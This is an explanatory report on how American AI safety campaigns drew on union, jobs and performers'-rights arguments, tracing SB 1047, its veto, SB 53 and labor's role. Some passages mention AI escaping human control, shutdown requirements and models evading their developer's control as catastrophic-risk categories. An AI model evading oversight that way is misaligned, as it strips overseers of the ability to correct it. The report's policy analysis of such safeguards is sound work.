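# Jobs, labor and creative-worker arguments in AI safety campaigns

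## What is being argued, and by whom

Since 2024, American groups that campaign for laws against AI catastrophes have sought allies among labor unions, Democratic politicians and entertainers, partly by talking about jobs, worker protection and performers' rights. Members of this movement, usually called the AI safety movement, fear that a very capable AI system could help someone kill on a large scale, or could escape the control of the people running it. Some think it could end humanity. Unions first objected to AI because of layoffs, workplace surveillance, and software that assigns shifts and discipline. The two groups have since worked on some of the same letters and bills, from California's SB 1047, a safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, to the fights in Congress in late 2026. People in the safety movement disagree about whether the partnership leads to stronger or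 weaker laws on catastrophes.

The campaigners' basic difficulty is that few voters share their main worry. In March 2026, protesters against the AI race gathered outside the San Francisco office of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people came, according to *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an April 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer. An AI-generated picture of the event showed a dense crowd and a banner reading "SAVE OUR JOBS", while the real signs were more like "IT'S SMART ENOUGH". The jobs slogan would probably have drawn more people. Existential risk, meaning human extinction or something close to it, came last among the public's AI concerns in a 2025 poll by Seismic, while job loss ranks fairly high.

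The industry also has far more money. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (political committees that may raise unlimited sums) backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, had by then reported raising more than $75 million. Safety groups cannot match that, but unions have millions of members who vote.

### Message, ally and clause

A framing is a choice about which side of an issue to emphasize. A legislator can present the same requirement to test AI models before release as a defense against biological weapons or as a check on companies that hope to replace office workers. Economic framing means presenting AI regulation as a matter of jobs, pay, working conditions or creators' rights.

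Economic concerns can enter a safety campaign as a message, through an ally, or as a clause in a bill, and commentators often fail to distinguish these. Alex McCoy, who leads work with the left at the advocacy group Humans First, is talking about messages when he argues that the protests that matter will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers. An ally is an organization with its own members and agenda. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, acted as an ally when it endorsed SB 1047, a bill about mass-casualty harm that gave performers no special protection. A legislator can write a clause, such as one creating a retraining fund, whether or not a union asked for it.

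Some groups deliberately combine a broad message with a narrow demand. PauseAI US, for example, wants a halt to the development of the most advanced AI. The group's Felix De Simone told a Transformer reporter in late 2025, for *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, that it welcomes people with any kind of worry about AI, provided they agree with its proposed solutions. A union is harder to include on those terms, because it has its own demands and can leave.

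### The safety groups and the unions

Four organizations do much of the work on the safety side. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the political arm of a San Francisco nonprofit that in 2023 published a one-sentence statement placing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It wants rules requiring developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, to test for dangerous abilities, write safety plans and guard against theft. Encode began in 2020 as a student campaign against biased algorithms and later co-sponsored SB 1047. It still works on deepfakes and children's safety as well as catastrophic risks, which probably makes it the easiest of the four for other progressive groups to work with. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group led by the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, lobbies for federal rules on frontier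 developers and against preemption, in which a federal law blocks or overrides state laws on the same subject. The Future of Life Institute makes the strongest demands. In 2023 it organized an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their largest systems for six months, and in 2025 it organized a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it.

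Organized labor is much larger and agrees on less. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, wants Congress to set minimum protections for workers and let states go further. Its technology institute helped lead a 2026 letter asking for this, which the Economic Policy Institute published as *Forty organizations call on Congress to center workers in federal AI legislation*. The signers include the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), which represents janitors, health aides and public employees, the American Federation of Teachers and the Writers Guild of America West, as well as Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation. The first harms the letter lists are discrimination, loss of privacy and economic insecurity. The Teamsters, who represent truck drivers and warehouse workers, have campaigned for laws requiring a human operator aboard self-driving trucks. SAG-AFTRA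 wants studios to get consent and pay whenever they use a digital replica, a computer-made copy of a real person's voice or likeness. The Writers Guild went on strike in 2023 partly to limit what studios may do with AI-written scripts.

The building trades (construction unions of electricians, ironworkers and others) are in a different position because their members build the data centers. Mills Rodrigo (2026) observed in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* that many unions see reasons to back the industry despite predictions of job losses across many sectors. Labor also does not need safety groups to get laws passed. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) declared victory in September when Newsom signed workplace AI bills it had sponsored itself.

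Newer groups recruit from both camps. In June 2026, tech workers and unions launched the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC with $5 million to counter more than $100 million from Silicon Valley (Constantin, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*). In October, a group named Guardrails Action warned politicians of "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulation (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*).

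### What each side would put in a law

A catastrophic-risk provision is a legal duty meant to prevent mass-casualty harm, attacks on critical infrastructure or loss of control over AI. For example, before training a very large model within the bill's scope, SB 1047 would have required a developer to build in the ability to carry out a full shutdown, which meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model the developer controlled.

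A worker provision is a clause on layoffs, surveillance, automated management, bargaining, retraining or income support. The Make AI Work for Americans Act, which Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced in September 2026, is built around one. According to Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026), the bill would create a federal trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities, paid for by the companies that benefit most from AI. The money would go to job training, paid work that carries a credential and a stronger safety net for people who lose their jobs. Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) quotes the Teamsters' president, Sean O'Brien, who praised the bill for putting working people "at the table", and Randi Weingarten of the teachers' union, who welcomed what she called a "Big Tech tax".

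A worker training fund and a shutdown switch for AI models address different problems, and they also draw different opponents. A shutdown requirement binds the few companies that train very large models. A rule on automated firing or workplace surveillance binds any employer that uses the software, including hospitals, retailers and local governments with no stake in frontier AI. If a safety group accepts such a rule into its own bill, those employers become its opponents. Putting the rule in a separate bill avoids that fight but gives the union less reason to lobby for the safety clause.

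### Two hypotheses

McCoy argues for the alliance as a source of political power. He told Transformer that a persuasive argument about safety will never outweigh the industry's money unless the movement joins with powerful constituencies. In his view, Congress will legislate on AI one way or another, and the organized groups that take part will decide what the law contains. This is the broader-coalition hypothesis, that economic arguments and allies bring a catastrophic-risk provision votes it would not otherwise get.

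Anton Leicht, a prominent commentator on AI policy, expects nearly the opposite. He worries that a popular movement that tries to address everyone's concerns will end up dropping existential risk, because measures that rally a crowd, such as a halt to data-center construction, do not necessarily make good policy. Crowding out is the conjecture that economic demands push catastrophic-risk provisions out of a bill or off an agenda. Both men's supporters can cite the Seismic poll. If voters worry least about extinction, campaigns may need to pair it with other issues to get it considered, but negotiators may also give it up first.

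The most useful evidence for choosing between them is in bill drafts, vote counts and the reasons officials gave at the time. If the broader-coalition explanation is right, some legislators or organizations must have started backing the catastrophic-risk provision itself after an economic argument or ally appeared. A union's name on a joint letter is weak evidence of this, because signing takes little effort. A lobbying campaign that the union paid for itself, or a changed vote, is much stronger evidence.

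Showing that worker protections crowded out safety rules also requires specific evidence, such as a negotiator trading the safety clause for the worker clause, or a legislature passing a worker bill and then letting the safety bill die on the ground that it has dealt with AI. It would also count if a union used up its influence with a governor on its own bill and had none left for the safety bill, though outsiders will rarely be able to see this. A weak final law is not enough, because industry lobbyists and cautious governors can cut a safety clause without any help from labor.

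Both hypotheses can be right about the same bill, if the coalition grows while the safety clause shrinks. Both can also be wrong, because the alliance may make no difference to either the worker bill or the safety bill where the two have different sponsors, opponents and committees. Judgments about cause will stay rough, since there are only a handful of cases and nobody can observe how the same legislative session would have gone without the union.

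### What economists know about AI and jobs

Campaigners who argue from jobs can quote the industry's own executives. Mills Rodrigo collected several executives' forecasts, including a 2025 warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that unemployment could reach 20 percent. Economists have so far measured nothing close to that. Neale Mahoney, Erika McEntarfer and Karsen Wahal reviewed the research in mid-2026 for SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, in *What is really happening to jobs?*, and judged the effect on total employment to be small. Since 2022 the unemployment rate had risen by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI, and by 0.85 points among the fifth least exposed. McEntarfer, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, nevertheless welcomed Kelly's bill.

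The argument that AI is already affecting employment rests mostly on data about young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025, revised 2026) used payroll records of millions of American workers through June 2026. They found no economy-wide displacement, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed work, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. The gap persists after controls for interest rates and remote work but narrows after controls for education. Some of the divergence also began before generative AI, so the economists call their findings descriptive, not causal.

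Other research is mixed. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a commentary from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that unemployment since late 2022 has risen more in exposed occupations, contrary to the Stanford comparison. He found that workers there are taking longer to find new jobs but are not losing jobs faster. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a spike in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026, when they thought AI use at work might be wide enough to produce one. They found no significant rise relative to earlier summers, older graduates or young workers without degrees, even after counting people who had stopped searching but wanted a job. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, attributed some of the relative decline in early-career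 employment, up to a quarter, to monetary policy.

The largest number in circulation dates from November 2026, when the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and the nonprofit RAISE US estimated that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. In the year to June 2026, entry-level postings were 3 to 8 percent below their 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely and barely changed elsewhere. The researchers cautioned that higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic-era hiring may account for part of the gap (Irwin and Brown 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The method cannot separate these causes, because the 1.5 million includes the effects of anything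 that slowed white-collar hiring after 2019.

The labor economist Guy Berger, who stresses that he is not an AI expert, is reasonably confident that there will be no persistent mass unemployment in the long run. In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, he still expects harsh disruption, with falling wages and costly moves for affected workers. The published research gives campaigners better grounds for saying that AI may be making it harder for young people to get office work than for saying that it is causing mass layoffs.

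Critics of the AI companies are not the only people making the jobs argument. Gina Raimondo, a Democrat and former commerce secretary, founded RAISE US with Eric Holcomb, a Republican former governor of Indiana, and it started with more than $500 million for education and training. Its anchor partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026). Raimondo has spoken of unemployment that "could destabilize our country and our democracy", and she also endorsed Kelly's fund. Frontier developers can support such spending on workers without accepting any new duty to test their models or be able to shut them down.

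## California's SB 1047 and the actors' union

In 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, took SB 1047 through the California legislature. The bill put duties on the developers of the largest AI models and offered workers almost nothing, but at least five labor organizations backed it. More than 125 actors, directors, musicians and other people in entertainment signed a letter supporting it. *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill* (Lovely, 2024) described the letter as the first organized celebrity effort to promote AI regulation beyond the entertainment industry's direct interests.

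### What the bill required

In California, a bill's sponsors are outside groups that promote it and often help write it. SB 1047 had three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode (then called Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action, an economic policy group that cared mostly about the market power of big technology companies.

The strictest version of the bill came out of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in June, and the committee's staff described it in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). It applied to a model only if training it took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million, or if a company gave such a model a large amount of further training. The staff estimated that 10^26 operations was roughly ten times the computing power used to train any model that existed at the time.

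The bill required developers to guard against "critical harm". This included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on the same scale from a model that, acting on its own, did something that would be a serious or violent felony if a person did it, along with other harms to public safety of similar gravity. The definition did not include unemployment, so a company could have replaced its entire staff with a covered model without causing a critical harm.

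The bill required a developer, before training a model, to secure it against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol listing the tests it would run and the conditions for a shutdown. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, add safeguards, and hold the model back if an unreasonable risk remained. After release, it had to certify compliance every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Companies that rent out very large computing clusters had to check who their customers were and be able to cut them off. The bill let the attorney general sue violators and protected employees who reported violations from retaliation.

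The bill's economic clauses concerned competition. They required sellers of access to covered models or large clusters to publish uniform prices, and the state to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a California Senate Judiciary Committee staff analysis for an April hearing, quotes Economic Security California Action's argument that Amazon, Google and Microsoft control the computing power and large models that smaller companies need, and can favor businesses they own. CalCompute's planners were also to study the state's spending on training technology workers, and whether the cluster would help keep technologists in public jobs. Apart from whistleblower protection for staff at AI companies, this study was the closest the bill came to a worker provision.

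### How the legislature changed it

Early drafts of Wiener's bill exempted a developer from most duties if it determined, before training, that its model would have no hazardous capabilities. The spring version required the developer to certify this under penalty of perjury. The California Chamber of Commerce pointed out that developers cannot test a model before it exists. The Senate still passed the bill 32–1 and sent it to the Assembly.

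The Assembly's privacy committee, chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, dealt with the Chamber's complaint by abolishing the exemption, so that every developer of a covered model would have to assess its risks. It made outside audits, optional in the earlier text, mandatory from 2028, and replaced an instruction to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models with a prohibition. It also put a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, under a five-member Board of Frontier Models and let the division adjust the size threshold from 2027. The committee made a concession on open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controls.

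In August the Assembly Appropriations Committee weakened the bill. It dropped the Frontier Model Division but kept the board, and it removed the penalty for perjury. A developer would have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that its model was safe. The committee also limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. A company that further trained someone else's model would take on the developer's duties only if it spent more than $10 million doing so, which exempted most startups.

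Much of this came from Anthropic, one of the few companies the law would have bound. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener adopted several amendments the company had suggested and that Anthropic became more supportive afterward. According to Lovely, the amendments responded directly to the company's earlier complaints. Anthropic then wrote that the revised bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs".

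The amendments did not win over the other critics. A group of House Science Committee Democrats (2024) thanked the bill's author and the Assembly for adding flexibility and clarity but still saw substantial problems with its basic construct. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) accepted that supporters had made changes in good faith but objected that the bill still regulated the development of models. The concessions won qualified approval from one company, while Google, Meta, OpenAI, the venture fund Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator remained opposed.

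The Assembly passed the amended bill 49–15 in late August. The announcement from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, quoted the three sponsors and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, but nobody from a union. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes, and the bill reached Newsom on September 9.

### When the unions and the stars came in

The supporters joined the campaign over about six months, though they usually appear in one list.

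| Supporter | When its support appears | Where the bill was | Form of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron Workers' district council for California | By April 2, 2024 | Senate committee | Registered support |
| SEIU California | By June 18 | Assembly committee, after the Senate's 32–1 vote | Registered support |
| SAG-AFTRA | September 10–11 | Governor's desk | Letter to Newsom and an appeal on X |
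| More than 125 entertainers | September 24 | Governor's desk | Open letter, after individual posts and videos |
| United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW) | Between mid-June and September 29 | Uncertain | On the sponsors' final list of supporters |
| California Federation of Labor Unions | Between mid-June and September 29 | Uncertain | On the sponsors' final list of supporters |

The first union on record as supporting SB 1047 was an ironworkers' council. It is not among the supporters registered for the June hearing, but neither is the Future of Life Institute, so the council probably had not changed its mind and just had not sent a new letter. The sponsors still counted the Iron Workers as supporters in September.

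The dates for UFCW, which represents grocery and meatpacking workers, and for the state federation are less precise because both names come from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a joint press release that the sponsors issued on the day of the veto. Neither organization is on the April or June lists. The same release gives the number of artists as more than 180, so more artists signed after the letter appeared.

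SAG-AFTRA, the best known of the five, did not call for support for the bill until September 10, in a post on X. The next day Lovely published its letter to Newsom, along with letters from the National Organization for Women (NOW) and Fund Her, a political committee that helps elect progressive women in California. The legislature had already passed the bill, so the union could no longer influence its text or the vote and could only try to persuade Newsom.

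### What the letters argued

In its letter to Newsom, SAG-AFTRA said the bill would make developers test for and guard against AI-enabled disasters, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and the development of bioweapons. The union said it "knows all too well the potential dangers that AI poses", citing nonconsensual deepfake pornography and the theft of its members' likenesses. It called SB 1047 a measured first step toward protecting its members and the public.

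That argument is partly economic, because a performer whose likeness is stolen can lose work. But the union used the theft as evidence that unregulated AI does real damage. In Lovely's account of the letter, the union did not ask Newsom to save acting jobs.

The two women's groups argued in much the same way. Christian Nunes, NOW's president, relied on warnings from AI experts and added that the harms would disproportionately affect women and other vulnerable groups. She reminded Newsom that women had voted for him because of his record on reproductive rights, equal pay and family leave. In an interview she described the bill as part of a wider effort to hold Big Tech accountable. Fund Her warned that once companies had built an independently thinking AI, it would be too late for guardrails. Both groups compared AI with social media, which Congress had failed to regulate early.

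The entertainers' letter followed two weeks later. Its signers included J.J. Abrams, Jane Fonda, Shonda Rhimes, Pedro Pascal, Mark Hamill and Ava DuVernay. They wrote that threats from AI "used to be the stuff of science fiction", and cited an open letter in which more than 110 current and former employees of top AI companies warned of biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure. They thanked Newsom for two bills protecting performers, which he had signed a week earlier, but wrote that SB 1047 "is not about protecting artists — it's about protecting everyone." They also reminded him that they had voted for him. Several had supported him in other ways, including Abrams, who had given $32,400 to his 2022 campaign, and Mark Ruffalo, who had backed him in the 2021 recall election.

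The most famous alliance between AI safety groups and organized labor hardly involved job-loss arguments. The unions and entertainers supported a catastrophic-risk provision, and the best-known among them cited that risk in arguing for it. In this report's terms, the campaign had an ally but no economic message or worker clause.

Jobs were a secondary concern. The Daily Dot reported that Ruffalo mentioned terrorist attacks, stolen jobs and deepfakes together in an Instagram post. After the veto, Ruffalo and Gordon-Levitt wrote in *Governor Newsom's Veto on the AI Bill Was a Mistake* that AI was threatening actors' livelihoods and that widespread job loss was one of the big problems ahead, before calling other risks "even more alarming".

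The comedian Adam Conover supported the bill without accepting the safety movement's view of AI risk. He said in a video that talk of a robot uprising was mostly fluff and marketing, but he thought the billionaires running the industry were creating real risks and doing too little about them. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, told KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, that people could back the bill without finding killer-AI scenarios plausible.

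It is hard to tell how much of the enthusiasm was spontaneous. A campaign page for creators and influencers, *Help spread the word!*, offered talking points, draft scripts and feedback from the bill's sponsors on videos. But a person in touch with the celebrities told Lovely that one of the signers had written the open letter and that many of them had read the whole bill. Sean Astin, a SAG-AFTRA board member who later became the union's president, sent Newsom his own detailed letter, arguing that no other bill dealt with the largest models and computing clusters.

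### Why the fear for jobs still mattered

Members' worries about work gave the actors' union a claim to be heard on bioweapons. SAG-AFTRA had struck for 118 days in 2023, with AI among the hardest points to settle, and had won consent and pay rules for digital replicas. Few other unions had already bargained with large companies over generative AI. Jason George, an actor on the union's negotiating team, told Lovely that performers were "the canaries in the coal mine" and that this was why the membership was so vocal.

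The strike had also given the leadership its members' support for acting on AI. In 2024 SAG-AFTRA was following 18 other state and federal AI bills, nearly all of them about entertainment matters such as replicas, deepfakes and copyright. SB 1047 was the first AI bill outside its own industry that the union had backed, which suggests that it saw AI as more than a threat to contracts.

Support from the actors' union is evidence for a modest form of the broader-coalition hypothesis. The union, which has about 160,000 members, got involved in AI policy because of its members' economic fears, and it ended up endorsing safety tests and shutdown requirements in their own right. But it did so only in September, and there is little sign that campaigners recruited it with an argument about jobs.

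The jobs case against SB 1047 was at least as prominent as the jobs case for it. In SIIA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), trade associations told the governor that the bill would undermine innovation and hurt the California economy. The Chamber of Commerce said the bill made the AI business too risky in the state. Opponents warned that companies might leave, and Meta, Google and OpenAI all raised the possibility. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called that threat "just theater", and Wiener pointed out that the law would bind any covered company doing business in California, wherever it had its offices. Even so, the governor was hearing that the bill might drive away his state's leading industry, and its supporters had no comparable economic argument.

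### The two digital-replica bills

On September 17, twelve days before the veto, Newsom signed two bills at SAG-AFTRA's headquarters in Los Angeles that the union had made a legislative priority. AB 2602 bars contract clauses that would let a company use a digital replica in place of a living performer's own work, unless the clause describes the intended uses in reasonably specific terms and a lawyer or union represented the performer in the negotiation. AB 1836 prohibits using a deceased person's voice or likeness in a digital replica without the estate's consent, and it removed existing exemptions for film, television and similar works.

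These bills specify what a studio must put in a contract and whose permission it must get. Neither requires AI developers to test, report or shut down anything, so a company could train a highly dangerous model and still comply with both.

The Senate approved AB 2602 by 37–1, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas* (2024). The opposition came from the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big studios, according to KFI AM 640's *Newsom Signs Bills to Protect Hollywood Actors from AI* (2024). SB 1047's opponents were instead AI companies and their investors, along with former House speaker Nancy Pelosi and other congressional Democrats from California.

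The union also put more work into its own bills, and started sooner. It credited its secretary-treasurer, the actor Joely Fisher, with lobbying the governor's office, and its vice president Jodi Long with testifying at a Senate hearing on AB 1836. Its visible effort on SB 1047 was a letter, a post on X, and the signatures of Fisher, the union's president Fran Drescher, its chief negotiator Duncan Crabtree-Ireland and 12 members of the national board. Drescher made her broadest statement about labor at the signing of the replica bills, where she said AI threatened workers "in all fields, in all industries everywhere".

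### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, the day before his deadline. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. It selected them by training cost and computing power, but he thought smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous, so the law could give the public false confidence. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was working in a high-risk setting, making critical decisions or handling sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to the most basic functions of a large system. He wrote that any framework should be based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

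In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he allowed that a California-only law might be justified. Staff of the Assembly privacy committee quoted that passage in their analysis of SB 53, the narrower bill Wiener introduced in 2025.

Wiener found the veto message inconsistent because Newsom faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He said he would have welcomed these criticisms during the session, while he could still amend the text. Ruffalo and Gordon-Levitt thought the reasons were a cover for industry pressure. Newsom's earlier remarks partly support their view. At the Dreamforce technology conference in mid-September, he expressed concern about a chilling effect on open-source developers and said that California led in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way. The veto message is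 mostly about regulatory design, though it opens by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Newsom may have been influenced by both industry interests and concerns about the bill's design. Addressing his objection about small models would require a broader law than SB 1047, which the companies would have liked even less.

### What the endorsements changed

There is no proof that the unions or stars changed any votes. The Senate passed the bill 32–1 in the spring, when an ironworkers' council was the only union on the April list of supporters. The Assembly passed it 49–15 before SAG-AFTRA sent its letter. SEIU, which has nearly two million members nationally and is influential in Sacramento, registered its support before the June hearing, early enough to have influenced the bill. But the committee staff said their June amendments addressed loopholes and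 unclear drafting, and did not mention labor. A lobbyist may have spoken privately with an Assembly member, but there is no public sign of it.

The endorsements did not persuade Governor Newsom to sign the bill. SAG-AFTRA's letter came out on September 11. About a week later, Newsom expressed doubts about the bill at Dreamforce but told the *Los Angeles Times* that he had not decided and that his choice on such bills "depends on who the last person on the call was". The entertainers' letter came out on September 24, and Newsom vetoed the bill five days later.

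The sponsors reported more than 4,000 calls to the governor's office in September and over 7,000 petition signatures. Even if every call had come from a different SAG-AFTRA member, the callers would have made up only about 2.5 percent of the union. The campaign had the support of the union's leaders and famous members, but probably not of much of the rank and file. That is a weakness if the point of allying with labor is to turn out voters.

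The endorsements did make the bill famous. Disputes over computing thresholds do not usually get headlines like the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI* (2024). After the veto, Wiener credited people from Hollywood, women's groups and youth activists with finding their voice on the issue.

### Did performers' rights push out safety?

The amendments to SB 1047 show no sign that a worker demand crowded out the catastrophic-risk provision. No version of the bill that went through committee contained a clause on layoffs, workplace surveillance, automated management or bargaining, so there was no such clause to trade for a weaker safety duty. SEIU registered its support outright in June, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy made their support conditional on changes. The June amendments tightened the testing and auditing rules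 and kept the price and CalCompute clauses.

The August cuts followed complaints from Anthropic and other opponents. CalCompute shrank along with the safety duties. The opponents organized by the R Street Institute noted that by then it had been reduced to a feasibility study, although Wiener's office still described the bill as establishing the cluster. If this economic clause had pushed the safety clauses aside, it should have come out of the process stronger. CalCompute did not end industry opposition either. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group, praised it in April but opposed the bill throughout.

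SB 1047 and the two replica bills reached Newsom on the same day, according to the Daily Dot. He signed the replica bills at the actors' union with great fanfare and vetoed SB 1047 before the month was out. The person in touch with the celebrities told Lovely that some of them felt Newsom had "played them", and that a few suspected he was deliberately trying to make the public think he had signed every AI bill that artists cared about. Others still trusted him to do the right thing. In his veto message, Newsom listed the AI bills that the legislature had sent him that year, including ones on deepfakes and workforce disruption. He later mentioned having signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks, which came close to saying that the state had already dealt with AI.

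This is still weak evidence that the replica bills led to the veto of SB 1047. The governor could have pointed to his other AI bills to justify a veto even if two of them had not protected actors. AB 2602 had passed the Senate almost unanimously, so signing it is unlikely to have used up much of the union's influence. The entertainers also treated the signings as a reason to ask for more, since their letter raised the subject by thanking him.

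The record fits a simpler explanation, that SAG-AFTRA could beat the studios but not the technology industry. In August, Newsom had negotiated a deal that killed proposals to make Google and Meta pay for local journalism, one of which the actors' union had also backed. Twice in two months, Newsom denied the union something that the largest technology companies opposed. The union won on replicas, where its main opponents were the studios.

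## State laws after the veto: separate bills for AI developers and for employers

After SB 1047 failed, California dealt with AI catastrophes and AI at work in separate bills, which had different sponsors and mostly different opponents. Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's narrower bill on frontier models, at the end of September 2025. Two weeks later he vetoed SB 7, which the California Federation of Labor Unions had sponsored to keep employers from letting software fire people. The federation came back with a narrower version, and Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, along with four other bills on AI in the workplace.

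### What SB 53 requires

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts to advise the state on frontier models. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, incident reporting, independent evaluation and whistleblower protection. SB 53 was already moving through the legislature. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53*, an early staff analysis, describes a bill about whistleblowers and CalCompute, a public computing cluster carried over from SB 1047. The Senate passed the bill 37–0 in May. Wiener added duties for developers after that vote, so it is weak evidence of senators' views on safety rules.

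The final bill applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, the same computing threshold as SB 1047. Most duties fall only on "large" developers, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". In it, the developer explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, how it reduces them, whether it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects its models from theft. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

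All frontier developers, large or not, must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may not retaliate against employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger or a violation of the law.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Mass layoffs do not count, nor did they under SB 1047.

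The committee staff described the bill as "a very light-touch approach". A developer chooses its own tests and decides how much risk is too much. Ignoring its published framework breaks the law, which gives a cautious company some reason to promise less in it.

### What was lost, and why

SB 53 leaves out SB 1047's shutdown requirement, its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, its outside audits, and its customer checks by computing-cluster operators.

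The largest loss between SB 1047 and SB 53 was liability. Under SB 1047, a developer whose model caused death, injury or property damage could owe up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train it, and up to 30 percent for a repeat offense. For a model that took $100 million of computing to train, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. More importantly, it penalizes a large developer for failing to publish or report, misleading the public or breaking its own framework. If a model kills a hundred people, its developer has not violated SB 53 for that reason alone, and the victims' families would have to rely on ordinary lawsuits.

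Much of this follows from the veto. Senator Wiener needed a bill that the governor would sign, and the working group had given him ideas that the governor could hardly call unscientific. Those ideas also suited some of the companies. Anthropic supported SB 53 and praised it for using disclosure instead of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates." Wiener's office presented the bill as a way to turn the companies' voluntary commitments into law.

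In early September, days before the final votes, Wiener amended the bill to remove the independent audits it would have required from 2030. The amendments also reduced the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, and removed whistleblower protection for contractors. The working group's influence does not explain these cuts, since the group had emphasized outside evaluation. The committee staff wrote that the changes were meant to address opposition concerns.

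The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said they would oppose it unless Wiener amended it again. They thought $1 million was too high a penalty for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. They also argued that the revenue threshold would miss small companies with dangerous models, an argument similar to Newsom's about SB 1047.

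### What unions did for SB 53

Three labor organizations registered support for SB 53: the state labor federation, SEIU California and the Iron Workers' district council. All three had backed SB 1047. SAG-AFTRA and UFCW had also backed SB 1047, but neither appears on the legislature's September 2025 lists of SB 53's supporters.

The bill's three sponsors, none of them a labor organization, were Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, which replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. When the Assembly committee's staff summarized the arguments for the bill, they quoted Anthropic at length but did not quote any union. The committee also warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the September amendments, so the unions may have been endorsing an earlier version with audits and larger fines.

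The lists do not show how often lobbyists raised the bill with legislators. The federation may have worked hard for SB 53 in private, but its visible campaign that month was for its own bill.

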